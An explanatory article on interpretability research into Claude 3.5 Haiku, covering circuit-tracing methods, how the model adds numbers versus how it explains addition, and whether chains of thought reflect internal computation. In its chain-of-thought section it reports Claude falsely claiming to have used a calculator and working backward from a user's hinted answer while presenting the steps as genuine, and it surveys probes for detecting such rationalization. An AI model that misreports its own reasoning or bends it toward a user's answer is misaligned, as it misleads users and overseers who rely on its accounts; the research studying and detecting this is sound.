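# How Claude adds, and whether its explanations match its reasoning: findings of Anthropic's 2025 Biology paper

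## The 2025 study and its method

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns methods for tasks such as adding numbers or naming capitals during training. Its developers do not program these methods in, and for the most part nobody knows what they are. A user can ask the model how it reached an answer and get a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not match what happened inside the network.

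In most earlier tests of whether a model's explanations match its reasoning, researchers changed something in the prompt, saw the answer change, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the change. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to look at the computation itself. The AI company Anthropic published their paper on 27 March 2025. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model, released the previous October.

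Two of the paper's case studies concern Claude's explanations, while the rest cover other subjects, such as how Claude plans a rhyme or why it sometimes invents facts. In one of the two, Claude adds 36 and 59 using parallel pathways but describes the school method of carrying the one. In the other, Claude's written reasoning on math problems reflects its internal computation in one case and departs from it in two. Both findings come from comparing Claude's words with an interpretation of its internal activity, so they depend on that interpretation being accurate.

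### How the tracing works

Claude reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or symbols. To produce one token, the network runs once through a stack of layers, a process called a forward pass. The new token is added to the text, and the next forward pass begins. Each token position has a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. Layers have two main components. Attention moves information from one position to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, using many neurons, which are simple units that each respond to some pattern in the list and add to it.

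If every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, a researcher could tell what a network was representing by noting which neurons fired. For years most of the field thought this hopeless. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous discouraging case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, which holds that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

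The companion paper on method, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes a way around this, which is to train a second network to imitate the MLP layers of the first. The second network's units are features, patterns of internal activity that tend to stand for one recognisable thing, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". Training minimised the sum of ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² over all layers, plus a penalty on feature activity, where *y* is the original MLP's output at a given layer and *ŷ* is the imitation's. The first term favours accuracy. The second keeps most features inactive at any moment, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one, so the network is called a cross-layer transcoder. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at an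 average token.

Researchers label a feature by looking at passages of text in which it is active and at the tokens it makes more likely. These labels are rough. For example, one of the features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped under "Texas" responds to text about law and government in the state.

The researchers replace the MLP neurons with these features to build the replacement model, a more readable approximation of Claude. For each prompt they study, they add error nodes, which correct for the differences between the two models, and reuse Claude's attention patterns unchanged. The corrected version gives exactly Claude's output on that prompt, but it contains parts that nobody can interpret.

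From this the researchers compute an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Each arrow has a strength:

strength of the arrow = activity of the sending feature × weight of the link

With the attention patterns held fixed, the strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see how much of the input to a "say Austin" feature came from "Texas" features and how much came from elsewhere.

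Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes with little influence on the output. At its usual setting, it removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. People then group features with related roles and draw the simplified diagram shown in the paper. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the cases they needed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says this work takes people a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words.

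The graph describes the imitation, so researchers test it by intervening in the original model. They turn a group of features down, typically past zero to a negative multiple of its normal strength, or turn up features that were not active. They then check whether later features and Claude's output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the results, which at least rules out redrawing the groups to fit.

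The paper's introductory example shows the whole procedure. Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". A direct arrow also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", bypassing "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

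### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They call these cases existence proofs and a biased sample. Such a case study can establish that Claude's explanation did not match its computation on a particular prompt, but not how often this happens.

Even when the method succeeds, its account is incomplete. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features miss very roughly a fifth of the MLP layers' output. They miss more on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

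The graphs also take Claude's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Claude picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but it left out the interesting step, which was how the network singled out 1945.

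A more basic reason to treat a graph as a hypothesis is that the replacement model, though trained to match Claude's activity, may produce the same output by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in several ways. The influence of one feature on another in the graph predicted fairly well the effect of suppressing the first feature, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the replacement model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match in direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

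The interventions are coarser than the graphs they test. Researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, try the change at several layers and use the layer where the effect is largest. The procedure also holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in Claude's output, such as the answer "Sacramento".

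Researchers at Goodfire, an outside interpretability company, tested the method on a mechanism that others had already worked out. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes how they trained the same kind of imitation on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and traced how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found readable features that favour larger numbers. But one of the most influential features supported much the same years whatever the starting year was, including 62 after a start in 90, whereas the neurons in the earlier analysis had tracked the starting year. This also seemed inconsistent with the passages in which the feature was most active, where it responded to the larger years. The team had no firm explanation for this second mismatch, but suggested that it might come from measuring one feature's effect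 in isolation. The result is a mild warning that features can look sensible and still suggest a mechanism that is not quite the known one.

Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean that a replacement model reaches its results by the same mechanisms as the original. Researchers also call an explanation or a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer) faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. The two senses are easy to confuse because a poor replacement model could make an accurate explanation look wrong. Below, "faithful" describes only explanations and chains of thought.

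These gaps make it hard to prove that Claude did not perform a computation. A computation may be missing from a graph because none of the 30 million features represents it, because it sits in an error node or in the attention patterns, or because pruning removed it. It may also depend on a feature being inactive, and by default the graphs show only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in about half the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether Claude had failed to plan the others or their features had failed to capture the plan. They also caution that finding no problem in a model with their tools would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe. Similarly, if Claude's written reasoning reports a calculation and the graph contains no trace of one, the calculation may still have taken place.

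### The return to neurons

Much of this trouble comes from replacing Claude's neurons with something else, which researchers did because they believed neurons were unreadable. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, a research group, and Stanford University challenged that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They pointed out that earlier comparisons had often measured the combined output of an MLP layer, which mixes its neurons' contributions. Measuring the neurons' own activity gave circuits about a hundred times smaller on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. A better way of scoring each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with learned features, and about 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost completely. They also criticized Ameisen and colleagues for never running their own tracing method on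 plain neurons. The 2025 comparison had used only neurons above an activity threshold.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups matching those Lindsey and colleagues had drawn for Claude: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states, and changing the strength of any group except "state" altered its top answer. On a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

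This supports the 2025 graph for Dallas. A different model, analyzed through different units, showed the same intermediate step, so the step is unlikely to be a by-product of the learned features. But this falls short of an independent discovery, because Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for, chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand, and relied on descriptions written by a language model. They also held attention patterns fixed, so tracing neurons removes the reconstruction error but still leaves those patterns unexplained.

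Ten months later, the challenge came from within Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) re-examined three objections to interpreting networks through neurons: that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that the way a network represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which are unrelated, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were indeed spread over many neurons, but those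 neurons were mostly related to the fact in question.

If the same holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 2025 team accepted a sizeable error to avoid a problem that was smaller than it looked. That weakens the case that the analysis had to start from learned features. It gives no particular reason to think the labels in the published graphs are wrong. The evidence from the interventions is also no weaker, because Claude's answer changed to "Sacramento" regardless of the units used to describe the change.

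Researchers still disagree about how far neurons simplify matters in large models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token through a few specialised blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single dominant role, though some had several. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in error across 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A graph of neurons in a large model would still need heavy pruning, and somebody would have to decide which parts matter.

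## How Claude adds two numbers and how it says it does

The graph for 36+59 does not fit either of the explanations in Anthropic's summary very well: that Claude might have memorised the answers to many sums, or that it might have learned the school method of adding column by column and carrying.

### Two paths to 95

The researchers gave Claude the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it reached the answer, 95. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could run all of them and plot each feature's activity at the equals sign, instead of guessing its role from scattered passages of text. On a grid with one number along each side, a feature that depends on the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular lattice.

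The simplified graph by Lindsey and colleagues has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. (The labels are rough, so they do not add up exactly.) The other path uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a lookup-table feature, which responds to that combination and promotes "the sum ends in 5". Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" promote 95. The fuller diagram by Ameisen and colleagues also has a path of intermediate precision.

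The philosophy paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the paths as two constraints that yield 95 only where they intersect. The following explanation of carrying is an inference from the graph, not a finding of the 2025 papers. Suppose the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and here it is 95. In the school method, 3 and 5 make 8 tens, and the 1 carried from 6+9 turns the 8 into a 9. Someone who forgot to carry would get 85, which is outside the range. The sizes of 36 and 59 include their last digits, so an estimate of their sum already includes the carry, and Claude needs no separate step for it. However, a bad enough estimate would make the answer wrong by exactly ten.

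The lookup-table features may look like a clumsy detour, since a feature that detected every pair of digits adding up to 5 would seem simpler. But a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active when the total passes a threshold, and this limits what it can detect. Let *p* be the contribution of the first digit and *q* that of the second, with the threshold already subtracted. Then

[*p*(1) + *q*(4)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(3)] = [*p*(1) + *q*(3)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(4)]

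A feature for "the sum is 5" must be active for both 1+4 and 2+3, so its input must be positive in both cases. If each digit contributes to that input separately, the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. At least one of the latter two must then be positive, so the feature also fires for 1+3, which is 4, or for 2+4, which is 6. A network therefore cannot get from separate digits to a general sum feature in one step. It can learn features for particular combinations of digits, and later layers can group the combinations with the same sum. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this constraint applies to the neurons of the original model as well as to the features of the model that imitates it.

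### Interventions and reuse

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the lookup-table and "ends in 5" features but left "near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. The two paths therefore seem largely separate in Claude itself.

The effects on the answer are less consistent. With the "6" features suppressed, Claude confidently answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if Claude had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the "9" features should give 92, because 6+6 is 12, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. Both answers do have the right tens digit and the wrong last digit, as the two-path account predicts, though it doesn't predict which wrong digit will appear.

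Suppressing the lookup-table features made Claude's answer spread over about five numbers. This is roughly what an estimate would give without a last digit to narrow it, which suggests that the estimate is more precise than it needs to be. Suppressing the later features for sums ending in 95 made the answer spread more widely.

A graph covers only one prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues also examined the fixed connections between the features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. They found the same arrangement more generally, with features for single numbers feeding lookup-table features, which feed features for the sum. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

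Claude also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations. Earlier measurements in the table had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and Claude predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and Claude can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. The graph for that citation includes five features from the plain sums, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

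The researchers then replaced the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is better evidence than the 98 and the 91, because the researchers substituted a specific feature and got the digit it implied. It also counts against the idea that Claude had memorised 36+59, since that sum doesn't appear in the citation.

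### Claude's explanation

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked Claude for 36+59 in one word, and Claude answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, Claude replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens", and gave the last step as 3+5+1=9.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the 95 that Claude gave in the conversation, in case it had added differently there than after the bare prompt "calc:", and found the same set of features. They did not trace the words of the explanation. The experiment therefore shows that Claude's description does not fit the computation behind its answer, but leaves open how Claude produced the description. Claude may have reproduced a familiar classroom account. It may also have worked through the sum again as it wrote, since it had to complete the small sums "6+9=15" and "3+5+1=9". In that case the explanation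 would fairly describe the second calculation, though not the one that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues say the gap arises because Claude learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's descriptions of carrying in its training text. But it learned to add directly, because training strengthened whatever internal steps led to correct predictions, and human text doesn't describe those steps.

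This is plausible, but the mismatch is smaller than the account might suggest, because Claude's explanation is about right for the ones column. Its first step, adding 6 and 9, has a counterpart in the graph. Claude has memorised the addition table for single digits and looks up this entry, though the path delivers only "ends in 5" and not the full 15. The other two steps, the carry and the addition of 3, 5 and 1, have no counterpart. Claude instead gets the tens digit from an estimate based on the whole numbers.

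The partial match does not refute the account, since a model that merely imitated people would also mention 6+9. But the experiment does not test the account directly. Researchers could do so by tracing the explanation and checking whether features from the original calculation contributed. They could also check whether models that add in different ways give different explanations. One reply about one sum is weak evidence for Anthropic's broader remark that Claude seems unaware of its own strategies.

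Claude got the right answer by a sound method and then correctly explained a different method, which weakens a common rule of thumb about competence. With people, a good explanation is usually a sign of competence, and a failure to explain counts against it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that such inferences are risky for language models, whose outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality.

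### How other models add

Since Claude's graph could have missed a carrying step, evidence from openly available models helps here. Researchers have studied them with quite different tools.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including two versions of Llama 3. They replaced parts of a model's activity on one sum with its activity on another and noted which replacements changed the answer. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers produced the result. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these neurons implemented a simple rule, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important ones to such rules. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises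 the scores of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models combine a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a general algorithm or memorising sums. Ameisen and colleagues regard Claude's features as much the same as these heuristics.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, saw more order. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number *a* roughly as

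helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model's activity. The first term places the number on a line, and each pair of waves places it on a circle. On the circle with period 10, a number sits at its last digit, like an hour on a clock face with ten hours. A model can then add by rotation. Starting at 6 and turning by 9 takes the hand past the top and round to 5, with no carry to record. The line and the circle with period 100 keep track of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, after earlier work on small networks.

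To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the activity for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. Inserting only the helix approximation of that activity raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial approximation. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. It worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it is probably only part of how the model represents numbers.

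A set of rules and a set of clocks may describe the same mechanism, because a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a simple rule and also has a period of 10. The clearest support comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, who traced much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in a single layer. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer instead left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum modulo its period. When the researchers removed just the two neurons that track odd and even, Llama's predictions spread to neighbouring numbers, much as Claude's did without its lookup-table features.

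Llama also uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6+8=14 and later converts 14 to February, rather than moving round the circle of twelve in which it represents the months. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying the relevant activity from the sum 6+8 into questions about months, which made Llama answer "February". Copying in the other direction often made it answer 14. For many questions that Llama got wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, it had computed the right sum (30) but failed to convert it to a month. Claude similarly uses addition features to work out citation years, another task that isn't phrased as a sum.

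An explanation in terms of columns might be closer to the truth for Llama than it is for Claude. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 and Olmo 2. In one example, they ran 347+231, which is 578, but gave the units group its activity from 261+512, which is 773. The answer became 573, so only the last digit changed. Such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units digit in Llama 3 8B, and in 33% for the tens. The groups together cover about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in that model, so this result is less specific than the one involving 28 neurons.

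### Whether models carry

The sums in that experiment involved no carrying. Baeumel and colleagues then repeated it with a carry, replacing the units group's activity with its activity from 347+415. The last digits, 7 and 5, make 12, so a model that carried would change its answer from 578 to 582. Llama 3 8B shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but the old tens digit. The neurons that produce the units digit therefore do not seem to adjust the tens digit for a carry.

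Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found information about carries in the internal activity of the chat version of Llama 3 8B as it added three-digit numbers. Yan trained probes, which are small classifiers that each read one piece of information from that activity. By layer 19 of 32, the probes could detect almost perfectly whether each column involved a carry, where guessing would be right half the time. But by the same layer, other probes could read the sum itself almost perfectly. Anyone who knows the two numbers and their sum can deduce the carries, so a successful probe does not show that the model used a carry to reach the answer.

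One can test whether a model uses the carry by changing it and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Dalton (2026) tried this on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted the incoming carry with 71% accuracy in an early version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Dalton trained each probe on fewer than 200 problems, which may partly explain why they did so much worse than Yan's.

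Dalton then took pairs of problems in which reversing one carry should change only one digit of the answer. One method learned which part of the model's activity to swap between the two problems. On 64 new pairs, this swap produced the predicted answer once for the early version and eight times for the final one. Copying activity directly from one problem to the other never produced the predicted answer. Pushing the activity in the direction the probes had identified did no better than pushing it in random directions.

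Olmo may still have an internal carry despite these failures. Dalton notes that the carry may be spread over many positions and layers, or that the interventions may have been in the wrong place. But the failures are consistent with the findings on Claude, which gets the tens digit right without a separate carry that researchers could find and change. Dalton knows of no earlier study that changed a digit inside a language model and got the carry to update correctly. For now, the only evidence that language models carry internally is that probes can detect carries.

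A model can also write out its carries. Asking the final version of Olmo to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1% on the problems it completed both ways. The early version's gain was not statistically significant, and an intermediate version did slightly worse, if anything. Working written by the final version also helped all three versions more than working written by the other two.

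Dalton tested whether the carries themselves mattered by preventing the model from attending to particular statements while it continued the calculation. Hiding the statement that applied a carry disrupted the relevant digit little more than hiding a random statement, probably because the preceding line usually contained the same carry. Hiding both lines disrupted the final version significantly more than hiding a random pair. But hiding both also disrupted other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry did not cause all of the damage.

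Another of Dalton's tests shows more plainly that written reasoning can determine the answer. It used ten problems that both the early and final versions could answer correctly without written reasoning, but on which the early version's written reasoning had ended in a wrong answer. Dalton gave both versions this faulty reasoning and let them continue from there. The early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final version on seven. Claude's account of 36+59 could not have influenced its answer in this way, because Claude wrote the account after answering.

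## Three chains of thought traced inside the model

Unlike Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, a chain of thought can help produce the answer, because it is part of the input to every later forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues traced steps in three chains of thought that Claude wrote for math problems and judged one faithful and two unfaithful.

### Where Claude got its numbers

In the faithful case, Claude needs the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. In the graph, Claude gets the 8 from the square root of 64. It may have memorised that root, as it has memorised the sums of single digits. Either way, the step is faithful because the operation Claude writes down is the one that produced the number.

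In the fabricated case, Claude needs the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute, at least not directly. It gives a value anyway and claims to have used a calculator. Claude had no calculator, so the claim is false. Lindsey and colleagues saw no evidence in the graph that Claude did some other calculation instead, and they think it was just guessing. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of inventing an answer with no regard for whether it is true.

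"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" does not rule out a computation that its method missed. For example, Claude might favour digits that are common in cosines, which tend to lie close to 1 or −1. About 29% of angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, although those values make up only a tenth of the possible range. A guess based on this would be a little better than an arbitrary one, but it still wouldn't be the calculation Claude reported.

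In the motivated case, the problem multiplies the same cosine by 5, and the user mentions working it out by hand and getting 4. Claude gives the cosine as 0.8 and presents it as a step toward 4, but according to the graph, it got 0.8 by working backward from the user's answer. Features for "4", taken from that answer, combine with "5" and "divide by 5" features to activate a group labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promotes "say 8". The "5" features draw on both the question and Claude's earlier words, "Multiplying this by 5".

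A direct calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a cosine of about 0.755 for 23423 radians, and five times that is about 3.78. Anthropic calls the hint of 4 incorrect, and in radians it is right only after rounding to the nearest whole number. (In degrees, the cosine is about 0.92 and the product 4.60.) Claude's 0.8 is close enough to 0.755 to look plausible. It is also the correct square root of 0.64, so a reader could not tell from the number alone which of the two steps was genuine.

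### Changing the features and the hint

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph for the hinted problem by suppressing each group of features in Claude itself. Suppressing any group weakened the groups that came after it. Suppressing "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made Claude less likely to begin with an 8, and suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its value away from 0.8. The effect of "divide by 5" is the strongest evidence that Claude works backwards, because the problem asks for a multiplication and gives Claude little other reason to divide. The effect of "4" is weaker evidence, because suppressing it would disrupt almost any use of the hint.

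The second test doesn't depend on the graph. Both prompts contained a suggested answer, which the researchers varied. On the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested. On the square-root problem, Claude always found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. So even someone who distrusts the replacement model can accept that the hint determined Claude's answer to the cosine problem. The evidence that Claude divided the hint by 5 still depends on the graph and the suppressions.

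The researchers designed these problems for this test and had a clear guess about what they would find, which someone auditing an ordinary conversation would not have. The graph also doesn't explain why Claude used the hint instead of saying it couldn't compute the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues suspect features related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or to using hints. But their method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't show why Claude attended to the 4.

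### Probes for motivated reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues also asked whether unfaithful reasoning leaves internal signs that generalise across prompts. If it does, software could flag such reasoning without anyone drawing a graph for each case.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such signs with probes. They gave multiple-choice questions from four datasets to three open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B). Each model answered every question once without a hint and once per option with a hint towards that option. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, or a tag in the prompt marking the "correct" choice. They labelled the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and aligned if it had also chosen that option without the hint. For the expert and tag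 hints, they discarded responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

A probe's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen motivated case a higher score than a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the models had written anything, the probes predicted motivated reasoning with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. On the narrower task of telling motivated from aligned reasoning, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though by a smaller margin for Llama. A stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

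Mirtaheri and Belkin also traced information about the hint through the reasoning. When Qwen received an expert's hint, a probe at one middle layer identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell close to chance (25%) midway and rose to 95% near the end, as if the model had returned to the hint just before answering. But probes could also recover the hint at the end when the model had not followed it, so information about a hint can evidently be present without deciding the answer.

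These results suggest, with caveats, that motivated reasoning has general signs. The probes worked on new questions, though with the same kinds of hint as in their training. An earlier study, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, had similar success with one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and one dataset. "Motivated" is also used more loosely here than in Claude's case, since it means only that the hint changed the answer, not that the model worked backwards from it. The early probes might partly be detecting uncertainty, since a model that is unsure of an answer is presumably easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour.

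Their models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them more readily on commonsense questions. Claude's behaviour loosely fits this pattern, because it kept its own answer when it could calculate one.

### Whether the answer comes first

A model needs no hint to settle on an answer before it starts reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a described order of objects. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the model's activity at the final colon. Their probe was a single direction,

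*w* = average activity before "yes" answers − average activity before "no" answers

and they scored each new question by how closely its activity pointed along *w*. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe was least accurate on the task where written reasoning helped most:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
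| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Across all five models, the AUC was above 0.98 on anachronisms and social acceptability, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

To test whether this direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the model's activity at every token it wrote. This changed answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it reasoned correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. One model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected this as implausible. But in a sample of 200 changed answers, the most common result was a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow from it, so the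 push often just damaged the reasoning. Because the push continued through the final answer, it may also have changed that answer directly rather than through an earlier decision.

They also replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers that had been correct. Misleading reasoning had more effect, and on the anachronisms task it reversed more than half of every model's answers. So even when the probe could predict an answer, misleading reasoning could still change it.

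The dots also changed few answers on logical deduction, where the probe was weak. A poor probe result doesn't prove that the model relied on the written steps, since it may compute the answer in the same forward pass that outputs it. Finding the answer early also doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful, because a model could find a square root before writing anything and then accurately describe how it found it.

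Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied small chains of equations and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three worked examples, the model writes out B = 5 and then A = 6. They trained separate probes to read the value of each variable at every layer and token position. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain of thought read A correctly 17.9% of the time and B 50.5%. During the chain of thought, the best probes read both almost perfectly. Eight other models showed the same pattern. The models can easily add 2 and 3 in a single forward pass, but they mostly did not do so until the chain of thought required the result.

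Kudo and colleagues then replaced parts of a model's activity with its activity on another problem and checked whether it gave the other problem's answer. It often did when they replaced activity in the written steps, but replacing activity in the question had little effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, each result depended mainly on the most recent line with the necessary information. For example, when the model was about to write B = 5, changing its activity on "B = 2 + 3" in the chain of thought changed the result, but changing its activity on the same equation in the question had almost no effect.

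Differences between the tasks largely explain why these findings differ, as Kudo and colleagues point out in discussing earlier work by Cox. A model can often judge an anachronism or a claim about sport from stored knowledge, but the equations require intermediate results, as does logical deduction, the task on which Cox's probes did worst. The equation study also had a narrower aim: its researchers supplied the format of the reasoning and tested whether the answer depended on it, not whether the model's state before writing had shaped the steps. The hinted cosine problem differs from both sets of tasks because the final answer was already in the prompt, and Claude only had to find a step that led to it.

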